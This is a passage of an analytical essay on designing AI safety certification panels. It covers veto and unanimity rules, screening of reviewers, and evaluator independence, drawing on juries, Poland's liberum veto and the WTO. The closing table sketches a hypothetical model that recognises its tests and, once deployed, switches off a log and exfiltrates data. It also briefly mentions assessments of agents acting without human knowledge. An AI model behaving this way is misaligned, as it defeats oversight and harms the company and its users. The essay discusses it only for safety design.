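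Expiry dates would give a single holdout more power. Each set of rules would lapse after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip whose rules had lapsed would lock down until its owner installed new ones. An approver who refused to sign new rules could shut down the whole industry and demand large concessions in return for signing. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has found a way round the controls on its own chips. It could withhold its signature so that everyone else's chips stopped working, and the others probably could not offer a concession worth as much to it as that advantage.

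To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules when negotiations fail. The right fraction is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. If an extension took a majority of three approvers, any two could hold out together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome that leverage if the two used it to insist on more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. Chips that prove which rules they are running would make secret extensions harder, although a state could claim to have lost some of its chips in transit.

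Aarne and Petrie's main alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which a change needs k of the n votes to pass. States could hold different numbers of votes, and a few large companies might negotiate their own. A state could block a change alone only if it held more than n − k votes. (Aarne and Petrie say n − k, which is one too few.) If a change needed 67 of 100 votes, for example, a state would need 34 to block it. A state with fewer would have to worry that a coalition might slow down the type of chip it relied on, say, or force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on an effective veto. They add that states might accept a supermajority rule as protection against concentrated power if none of them could tell whether it would be the one outvoted.

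Aarne and Petrie also make a case for keeping the veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, it may be right that development goes ahead only with the consent of all the major parties. A deadlock would do less harm if the veto covered only chips used for AI research, and chips running existing systems fell back on a permanent baseline when their rules expired. This fallback ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, would still allow ordinary and small-scale computing. A holdout could then stop research without also switching off a hospital's software.

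The fallback would also make a k-of-n rule easier to accept, since an outvoted state could decline the new rules and accept the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would tolerate losing frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the fallback to be technically very hard to build into early versions. They also consider a ratchet that allows rules only to be loosened. This would remove the fear of abusive new rules but prevent governments from tightening them when evidence of a danger appeared.

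### How often juries deadlock

American criminal juries offer a large record of how often unanimity fails. *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002), a four-year study by the National Center for State Courts, draws on complete records of felony trials from 30 state courts and partial records from 16 more. On average 6.2% of juries hung, but the rate ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles County. In federal criminal trials from 1980 to 1997, the average was 2.5%.

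These rates are far lower than independent voting would produce. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 10% chance of disagreeing with the rest, 72% of juries would deadlock. But jurors talk, and a quarter of those in the study changed their minds during deliberation. Others went along with a verdict they would not have chosen themselves. Deadlock is therefore rare partly because jurors persuade each other and partly because some suppress their doubts, which makes strict rules weaker than they look.

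The researchers then studied 382 trials in four courts in detail, sending questionnaires to the judges, lawyers and jurors. In 46 trials the jury failed to agree on at least one charge, and in 27 of those it agreed on none. Juries hung in 3.1% of trials in the Bronx and in about 22% in Washington, D.C., although both courts required unanimity.

Only one or two jurors held out in 42% of the hung juries (about 19 juries, or one trial in twenty). The rest had larger minorities, so a rule that tolerated two dissenters would have left most of the deadlocks in place. Most hung juries were evenly split, or nearly so, at their first vote. They took that vote within the first ten minutes on average, according to the US National Institute of Justice's NIJ Journal.

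The journal's 2004 summary also gives the main reason why each of the 46 juries hung:

| Main reason | Juries |
|---|---|
| Weak case | 27 |
| Doubts about police testimony | 7 |
| Concern about fairness | 7 |
| Complexity of the case | 2 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Most holdout jurors seem to have had sincere doubts. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that holdouts considered the police less believable and the defence case stronger than did jurors who privately disagreed but gave way. They found no support for the popular image of the holdout as a juror with a political agenda, and neither race nor any other demographic trait predicted deadlock.

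Jurors with an ulterior motive are unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire, so the study probably undercounts them. Courts also screen jurors for conflicts of interest, and jurors usually meet once and have nothing to trade. Reviewers of AI systems, by contrast, will often work for the developer, a competitor or a government, and will meet again to review the next model. Juries are therefore a better guide to how often honest disagreement blocks a decision than to how often bargaining would.

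If weak evidence causes most deadlocks, better evidence should resolve some of them. Judges in Maricopa County, Arizona, one of the four courts, can let the lawyers present more evidence or argument when a jury reports that it is deadlocked. A deadlocked certification panel could similarly order another test.

### The Polish parliament's liberum veto

In Poland-Lithuania, outsiders had more than a century to exploit a unanimity rule, the *liberum veto*, which allowed a single deputy to end a session of the parliament, the Sejm. In principle, deputies spoke for the regional assemblies of nobles that had sent them, and the rule protected a region from being overruled by the others.

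Many accounts date the first use of the veto to 1652, when a deputy refused to let a session run beyond its time limit. In 1669 a deputy became the first to break up a session before its scheduled end, and by 1688 a deputy could do so before the chamber had elected its speaker. An objection to one measure cancelled everything else the session had passed, because the nobles treated its acts as a single whole.

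Between 1573 and 1763 the Sejm held about 150 sessions, and 53 of them passed nothing. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. The failures clustered towards the end of the period, and only one session succeeded during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763. Foreign powers paid for many of the objections, since bribing a deputy was far cheaper than fighting a war. Jędruch credits Russia with 11 of the disruptions between 1697 and 1763, and Prussia and France with seven each. Kings and noble factions also used the veto for their own purposes. Sessions broke up more often late in a king's reign, when the succession was at stake, which suggests that deputies rarely objected to the measure itself.

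The veto also made reform difficult, since anyone who benefited from it could use it to block its repeal. Reformers introduced majority voting on some economic matters in the 1760s, but the constitution of 3 May 1791 was the first to abolish the veto outright. They passed that constitution in a "confederated" Sejm, a special session that decided by majority. Within four years, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country.

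Many historians count the veto among the main causes of that collapse, but Mindaugas Šapoka, writing in ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*, thinks they exaggerate. A deputy who objected had little chance of succeeding unless powerful backers hurried him out of the chamber before his colleagues could persuade or threaten him. The majority sometimes searched the city for him and posted guards at the gates. If he came from a minor district and sat at the back, the Sejm could fail to hear him. Regional assemblies took over urgent business when a session broke down, and Šapoka doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state.

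Dalibor Roháč goes further in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (2008), arguing that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and peace at home in a deeply divided country during religious wars elsewhere in Europe. A rule that prevents a majority from persecuting anyone can be worth some deadlock. However, this defence concerns laws that oppress a minority, and it applies less well to a parliament that must also raise an army.

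Two features of the Polish rule made bribery unusually rewarding, and a certification scheme could avoid both. First, a single objection destroyed a whole session's work, but a reviewer's objection could be limited to stopping one system at one step. Second, Šapoka's account implies that the person behind the objection was often a wealthy patron whom nobody could hold responsible, so a panel should know who employs and pays its members.

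### The World Trade Organization's empty court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and makes most decisions by consensus. Its dispute rules define consensus as no member present formally objecting, which gives each member a veto. When members have a dispute, a panel issues a report, which the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body. That body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Filling a vacancy requires consensus, and the United States has blocked it for about nine years.

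Terms on the WTO Appellate Body began to run out in June 2017, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, a paper from Japan's trade ministry. Two more expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) reports that this brought new appeals to a standstill. The last member's term ended within a year. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

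It is hard to tell which kind of holdout the United States is. American officials say that the Appellate Body created obligations that members had never agreed to, and they have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* notes that other members have shared some of these concerns, which suggests that the United States is a sincere doubter. A bargainer should have been open to an offer. In November 2019, after two years of talks, members drafted a decision that met several American complaints, for instance by limiting appeals to questions of law. The body still stopped working two weeks later, according to South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body Despite Concessions Offered* (2019). The offer may have been too small, or the United States may have preferred no court at all.

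The United States soon had a reason to prefer a vacant Appellate Body. In September 2020 a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed that October (Stewart 2020, *WTO Dispute Settlement Body Meeting of October 26, 2020*), although nobody was left to hear the case. With the appeal pending, it kept the tariffs through two administrations. The Korean journalist 도, in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*, concludes that the real motive for blocking appointments is to keep a free hand in trade policy and to use the appointments as leverage, which would make the United States both a rival and a bargainer.

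Members call this an "appeal into the void". A WTO official counted 25 such appeals, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many losing countries choose not to use the loophole.

One objection does not have the same effect on every decision of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit:

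| Decision | What one objection does |
|---|---|
| Appoint a member of the Appellate Body | Blocks it for as long as the objection lasts |
| Set up a panel, first request | Delays it until the next request |
| Set up a panel, second request | Nothing, unless every member opposes the panel |
| Adopt a panel's report | Nothing, unless every member opposes it |

At the meeting in November 2026, the United States also objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. If Brazil asked again, it would get the panel unless every member, including Brazil, opposed it. The United States could therefore delay the panel by only about a month, but it could delay the other proposal it objected to at that meeting for as long as it likes.

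Panel reports are adopted almost automatically because adoption is the default and the winner of a case will never vote to reject a ruling in its favor. But this default depended on an appeals court whose members could be appointed only by consensus, so a country that could not block a ruling directly could block it by keeping the court empty. Making an AI safety rule hard to veto is therefore not enough. If a regulator can halt a dangerous system by default but its board needs every government's consent to appoint a director, one government can disable the regulator by withholding its consent.

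A holdout can also prevail when an agreement expires unless it is renewed by consensus. Since 1998, WTO members had repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films. At a ministerial meeting in Cameroon they failed to reach consensus on another renewal, and the promise expired on 30 March 2026. Opponents only had to withhold consent until then, without persuading anyone that duties were a good idea.

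Members who wanted binding rules then agreed on them separately. By May 2026, 60 had signed up to a ban on such duties. For appeals, 61 members have joined an interim arrangement that replaces the Appellate Body with arbitration. According to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the arrangement has resolved two appeals, and the WTO's director-general sees more value in its members' promise not to appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. The United States, whose measures cause many of the disputes, has not joined the arrangement.

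### What deadlock would cost in AI

A refusal delays any benefits of the system, and the length of the delay depends on the kind of objection. In the seven-reviewer example, unanimity refuses 52% of safe systems by mistake. If the developer could reapply every three months and the reviewers' errors were independent each time, a safe system would need about two attempts, and the average wait would be a little over three months. If one reviewer objects every time, the system is never certified. The 102 refusals at the WTO are closer to that case.

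Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on what people learn from it. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and six more months of testing would expose the problem in 60% of the unsafe cases. Waiting gives up half a year of benefits if the system is safe, and it prevents the harm in 3% of all cases. The delay is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 16 times the benefit of one year's use. Without testing, the delay would give up the same benefits and prevent far less harm, although governments might use the time to prepare.

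The harm from blocking a system also depends on what the developer already has on the market, and it was small when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Blocking the first good AI system for designing antibiotics would do much more harm, mostly to patients, who are unlikely to have a seat on the panel.

Developers and states can also leave the scheme. A developer that is sure its system is safe expects a 48% chance of approval from the unanimous panel and an 85% chance under a 6-of-7 rule. If it could earn 60% as much by releasing the system somewhere without review as it would with approval, it would do better to leave the unanimous scheme but stay in the 6-of-7 scheme. This comparison ignores fines, lost reputation and any ethical concerns the company may have, all of which make leaving less attractive.

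A stricter rule could lose its benefit if even a few developers avoid review because of it. In the seven-reviewer example, moving from 6-of-7 to unanimity cuts false approvals from 0.4% to 0.02%. That gain would disappear if the change also led the developers of 0.4% of unsafe systems to skip review. Roughly the same holds when some unsafe systems fool the whole panel, because the stricter rule still saves about 0.4 percentage points. Panel designers should therefore worry more about whether developers can legally go elsewhere than about requiring the seventh vote.

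Poland's regional assemblies and the WTO's interim appeals show that people can work around a deadlocked institution and preserve much of what it did. With AI, the people who leave the scheme may be those it most needs to include. Aarne and Petrie's chips would make leaving harder, because a state that rejected the rules would have its own chips lock down. But the lockdown would also benefit anyone who had stockpiled unregulated chips or built a secret data centre, and a long deadlock would give governments more reason to do both.

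Defenders of strict rules can reply that reviewers should refuse certification while doubt lasts, just as a jury has not malfunctioned when it fails to convict on weak evidence. On this view, a developer who cannot persuade seven reviewers has not yet shown that its system is safe, and it should produce better evidence rather than need fewer votes. The jury figures partly support this, because weak cases explain most deadlocks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty rests on the same reasoning, since a deadlock would leave its ban in place.

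The reply works only if the doubt is real and the refusal stops the danger. It does not defend a holdout who wants a concession, or a competitor's nominee who would reject any evidence. It also does not apply to a system that is already running, or to a safety rule that lapses unless everyone renews it, because deadlock then allows the dangerous activity. If refusal binds every developer, as the draft treaty is meant to ensure, each extra month of delay forfeits some benefits but adds little danger. If it binds only one company, rivals continue the same research, and the panel's caution may only change which developer finishes first.

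## Can the choice of reviewers defeat the veto?

A developer that dislikes a strict panel need not leave the scheme if it can influence who sits on it. Suppose that 20% of qualified experts would object to a particular system, and that any one objection blocks it. A random panel of seven has a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of containing no objector. If whoever appoints the panel leaves out half of the likely objectors, only 11% of the remaining experts would object, and the chance of a panel without an objector rises to 44%. If the appointer leaves out nine in ten, the chance rises to 84%, even though all seven reviewers still hold a veto.

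### Why strict rules reward screening

If a share *q* of experts would object and screening removes a share *s* of those objectors, objectors make up *q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*) of the remaining experts. The same screening helps the developer much less under a laxer rule.

| Rule | Random panel | Half of objectors screened out | Nine in ten screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or individual veto | 21% | 44% | 84% |
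| Six of seven | 58% | 82% | 99% |
| Simple majority | 97% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

*Chance that the system passes when 20% of experts would object.*

If the release is worth $100 million to the developer, screening out nine in ten objectors is worth $63 million under unanimity, $41 million under a 6-of-7 rule and $3 million under a simple majority. Packing a majority panel would be profitable only if far more of the experts opposed the release.

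Screening out likely objectors does some good if they are wrong. In the seven-reviewer example, 70% of reviewers would object to an unsafe system and 10% to a safe one. An appointer who could predict their votes well enough to leave out nine in ten objectors would raise the share of safe systems that a unanimous panel certifies from 48% to 93%. But the share of unsafe systems that it certifies would rise from 0.02% to 23%. Seven approvals would then multiply the odds that a system is safe by about four instead of 2,187. Few appointers could predict votes that well unless they had sounded out the reviewers first, but they might easily know who is generally cautious.

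Objections can also be lost when the appointer doesn't exclude the objectors. Objectors may decline to serve, resign, or keep quiet so that the appointer asks them again. These losses can have a large combined effect without being blatant. If the appointer left out half of the objectors, half of the rest declined and half of those who served kept quiet, the chance that the system passes would rise from 21% to 81%.

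### Juries in capital trials

Death-penalty trials in the United States are the closest case that researchers have studied. The judge removes prospective jurors who say they could never vote for death. In most of these trials the same jury decides guilt and then the sentence, and both decisions normally need all twelve votes. Removing people because of how they would vote on the sentence therefore also removes possible holdouts from the decision on guilt.

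An Illinois law let prosecutors remove any potential juror with "conscientious scruples" against the death penalty. They removed 47 people from William Witherspoon's jury pool, only five of whom had said they would never vote for death. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court threw out his death sentence because the state had stacked the jury in favor of death. The Court still allowed judges to remove people who would automatically vote against death. It left the conviction in place because it found the evidence that juries without opponents of the death penalty convict more readily "too tentative and fragmentary".

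The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth and her colleagues later gathered better evidence. Fitzgerald and Ellsworth (1984), in *Due Process vs. Crime Control*, surveyed 811 people eligible for jury service in Alameda County, California. Of those who said they could judge guilt fairly, about 17% would never vote for the death penalty, and black people and women were more likely than others to be in this group. The people a court would keep had general attitudes more favourable to the prosecution than those it would exclude.

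Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict and on the Quality of Deliberation*, tested whether attitudes to the death penalty affect verdicts. They showed 288 adults a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial lasting about two and a half hours, after leaving out anyone who could not judge guilt fairly. Before any discussion, 78% of the people whom a court would have kept on a death-penalty jury voted to convict, against 53% of those whom it would have removed. After an hour's deliberation in juries of twelve, the figures were 86% and 66%. Members of juries that included two to four people whom a court would have removed remembered the evidence better and were more critical of the witnesses than members of the other juries.

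The gap between the two groups is large, but the effect on a typical jury is smaller. If 17% of jurors are 25 percentage points less likely to convict than the rest, removing them shifts the average first ballot by about half a vote out of twelve. That would matter mostly in close cases, or where a single holdout can prevent a verdict.

The Supreme Court considered this research in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). The judge at Ardia McCree's trial in Arkansas had removed eight people who could not vote for death, and the jury convicted McCree but gave him a life sentence. The Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It counted six studies that bore directly on whether these juries convict more readily, three of which it had already found inadequate in *Witherspoon*. The other three used volunteers who were not deciding a real defendant's fate, and two of these had not simulated a jury's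 deliberation. None showed how often an excluded juror would have changed a verdict. The Court also complained that most of the studies had not separated out people whose opposition to the death penalty would keep them from judging guilt fairly, though Cowan and colleagues had done so, and their jurors had deliberated.

The Court then assumed that the studies were right and ruled that this made no difference. It reasoned that the Constitution requires each juror to be impartial but does not require a balance of viewpoints, and that the same twelve people could have been chosen for the jury by chance.

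The Court's doubts about the research methods still apply, since nobody has measured the effect on real verdicts. The Court's argument about luck is much weaker for a certification panel, whose designer cares how often the panel makes mistakes. A random panel would contain no objector 21% of the time, compared with 84% after heavy screening.

A reviewer who would refuse every AI system, whatever the evidence, resembles a juror who could never vote for death, and a designer has a fair reason to exclude both. The experiments suggest that excluding them would also remove people who read evidence more sceptically. Courts could avoid this by having a separate jury decide the sentence. A certification scheme could likewise let such a reviewer judge whether a test was sound, but not vote on release.

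### Who chooses the evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI companies have no veto, so the way they are chosen can show only the conditions under which reviewers might be screened. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for its first embedded assessments, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

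Some of the evaluators have other ties to the companies. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that the press releases on the partnership did not address the conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, though he thinks its assignment looks much like contract work.

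The two companies' treatment of METR, a nonprofit that both have let in, is evidence against the idea that companies simply screen out critical reviewers. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. OpenAI also chose METR, less than three months after METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had published an unflattering account of the attack on Hugging Face.

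So neither company has excluded all its critics. But a company that tolerates a frank adviser might be choosier if that adviser could stop a release, because losing a product is worse than being embarrassed by a critical review.

Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave too few qualified reviewers. NPR reports that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of the companies. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, which deals with the clearest conflicts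 without excluding too many reviewers.

### Objectors who decline, leave or lose their jobs

Resignations can remove objectors even when the appointer would have kept them. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, wrote that he had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and he gave up equity so he could criticise it. People who resign for that reason may influence the public debate more, but if they had held a veto, the company could replace them with someone less worried about safety.

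The wording of the rule can make the veto easier to defeat. If certification needs approval from all sitting members, an objector's resignation removes the objection immediately. If it needs approval from the holders of all seven seats, the resignation blocks certification until the vacancy is filled, but whoever appoints the replacement may be the person who wanted the approval.

Outside evaluators can also drop out by refusing the terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got only four. According to AEF-1, the field's voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortage of time, but an evaluator that insisted on 20 days would have had to decline. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power"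 and can almost dictate terms. If so, the evaluators who accept will tend to be those content to judge on less evidence, and the public may never learn who refused.

Employees face the harsher risk of being fired. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood, wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang wrote that the stated reason was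 that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI gave a different account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders repeated the charge that the three had mishandled sensitive information. They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, but gave no further details. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes the company punished them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

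Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings to cut off METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR six weeks later. The three researchers also warned that their former colleagues had become less willing to speak. The firings could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because a reviewer deciding whether to object will consider what she believes happened to the last people who objected.

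### Reviewers who want to be asked again

A reviewer who serves repeatedly has a reason to avoid offending whoever reappoints her. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and openly gave as its grounds the reasoning in appeals he had helped decide. Any remaining member who hoped for a second term then knew that an unwelcome ruling could prevent it.

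METR has openly acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with AI companies influenced one of its assessments. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote that its need for good relationships had influenced both this design and smaller decisions, such as how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and expects future assessments to need clearer standards on disclosure.

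METR and Redwood made a similar admission about their Hugging Face report. They said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls, and that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from redacted material. This motive is more sympathetic than wanting repeat business, because the public learns less when a company stops inviting evaluators. But on a veto panel, the same reasoning would lead a reviewer to withhold an objection now so that she is still on the panel to make a more important one later, and she could reason this way at every release.

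The evaluators' silence also makes their views harder to interpret. If a reviewer reports only the claims she could defend against the company's lawyers, a mild report could mean that she found little or that she could not prove much.

### What evaluators may publish

Control over publication affects how much an evaluator loses by objecting. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade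 secrets to rivals.

Anthropic replied that this did not fairly describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, and said it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. The dispute is hard to settle by good faith alone, because details of how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and the best evidence of a danger.

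Anthropic set out terms on 15 October that divide evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Only METR has reached the top tier, which adds employee-level access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's promise that it cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand.

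Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank's supervisor assigns the examiners, and the bank cannot move a disappointing one to a lower tier. An evaluator has to earn Anthropic's confidence to rise through the company's tiers, and no public information indicates whether a harsh first report would help or hurt its chances.

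OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are tighter in some respects. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only with employees on an approved list, and they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Korbak said the chief executive had overpromised "employee-like access" and that the company wanted to withdraw the promise quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

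Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better than the interview rules suggest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to hide that something is missing.

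Evaluators had asked for more. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, lists five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. Companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees.
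- Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms and have unfiltered contact with the board. Companies should limit redactions to a few critical interests and to a fixed period.
- Companies should not retaliate against unwelcome findings, and funding should continue after them.
- Evaluators should have access like that of senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff.

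Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to violate the condition on independence, and OpenAI's approved list does not meet the condition on access. The protection against retaliation would most help a reviewer who wants to be asked again. But the conditions on independence only limit whom a company may choose, so a company could meet all five conditions and still pick the least worried of the qualified evaluators.

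The condition on publishing disagreement would make such a choice easier to detect. Suppose surveys regularly found that 20% of outside experts would object to each new release, but five releases in a row won unanimous approval, each from a new panel of seven. If the panels were chosen at random from those experts, this would happen about once in 2,500 tries. It wouldn't be proof by itself, because the panels might have seen better evidence than the outsiders, but it would justify asking how the appointer had chosen the members.

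### Taking the choice away from the developer

The best evidence for having an outsider appoint reviewers comes from factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people re-measure a sample of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the remaining plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

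The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Re-measurement may account for much of the effect, and a smoke measurement is much easier to check than a judgment about whether a model is deceptive. Still, the experiment shows that members of the same profession can give very different answers depending on who hires them. A regulator, a court or an independent foundation could assign AI reviewers and pay them from a levy on all developers. The September accord between the White House and the companies requires an external evaluator but leaves the choice to each company.

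Choosing reviewers by lot, as courts do when they summon jurors, prevents even an outside appointer from picking favourites, but the result still depends on who is on the list. If the list left out nine in ten of the likely objectors, a system reviewed by seven reviewers drawn from it would still pass 84% of the time. Because there are only a few dozen organisations to draw from, the criteria for joining the list would need to be public, and anyone left off should be able to appeal. Drawing lots also doesn't prevent those chosen from declining to serve.

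A single fixed term removes reviewers' incentive to please whoever appointed them in the hope of reappointment. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve one term of up to twelve years and cannot be reappointed. In AI, reviewers' skills would be badly outdated after twelve years, but a single term of two or three years would keep most of the benefit. Reviewers might still hope for a job at the company afterwards, so the rule would need a waiting period before they could take one. A fixed term would also make it harder to replace reviewers if the developer had already packed the panel.

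Appointing reviewers before anyone knows which system they will judge makes it harder to select lenient ones, because the appointer can't choose people by their reaction to a particular flaw. The US Food and Drug Administration has standing advisory committees whose members serve fixed terms, but it can add temporary voting members for a particular meeting. A company could exploit a similar exception by adding reviewers to reach a quorum or win a majority. Under unanimity, extra reviewers can only add objections, so the danger is that a more lenient substitute will replace a regular member who is unavailable.

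No safety panel seems to have tried publishing refusals to serve, although financial regulation has a similar rule. When the auditor of a listed American company resigns, declines to stand again or loses the contract, the company must say so publicly and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. A certification scheme could publish the same information for every reviewer who turned down a seat or left early. Many people decline because they are busy, and some would not want their reasons published, so the list would be an unreliable sign of problems. It would still have revealed a case such as an evaluator refusing to test a model in four days.

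The most direct way to address the selection of reviewers is to let critics nominate some of them. In investment arbitration, the investor and the state each usually name one of three arbitrators. Albert Jan van den Berg (2010), in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration*, examined about 150 decisions and found 34 dissents, nearly all of them by the arbitrator the losing side had appointed. Each side presumably looked for somebody who already shared its view, so the nominees were not necessarily dishonest.

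Those arbitrators could only dissent, whereas a critics' nominee with a veto could stop every release. That would bring back the problem of a holdout who will never be satisfied, and developers would demand the right to reject nominees. Critics' seats therefore work better if the nominee can demand evidence and publish a dissent but not block a release alone. If the nominee does have a veto, the scheme needs a way to distinguish an objection to the system under review from an objection to all systems.

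## Should an objector have to name a failure scenario or a test?

Making objectors explain what is wrong with a particular system is one way to tell whether they object to that system or to all systems. How much explanation to require is a separate choice. For the earlier example of a reviewer who suspects that a model recognised its tests, the table lists what she would have to submit under four versions of the requirement.

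| Requirement | What she would have to submit |
|---|---|
| A written reason | A note that the model may have recognised the tests, so its good results prove little |
| A failure scenario | An account of how the model, once it noticed that customers and not testers were using it, would switch off a log and copy data out of the company |
| A deciding test | A plan to suppress the model's internal signs of knowing that it is being tested, rerun the tests, and drop the objection if misbehaviour stays below a stated rate |
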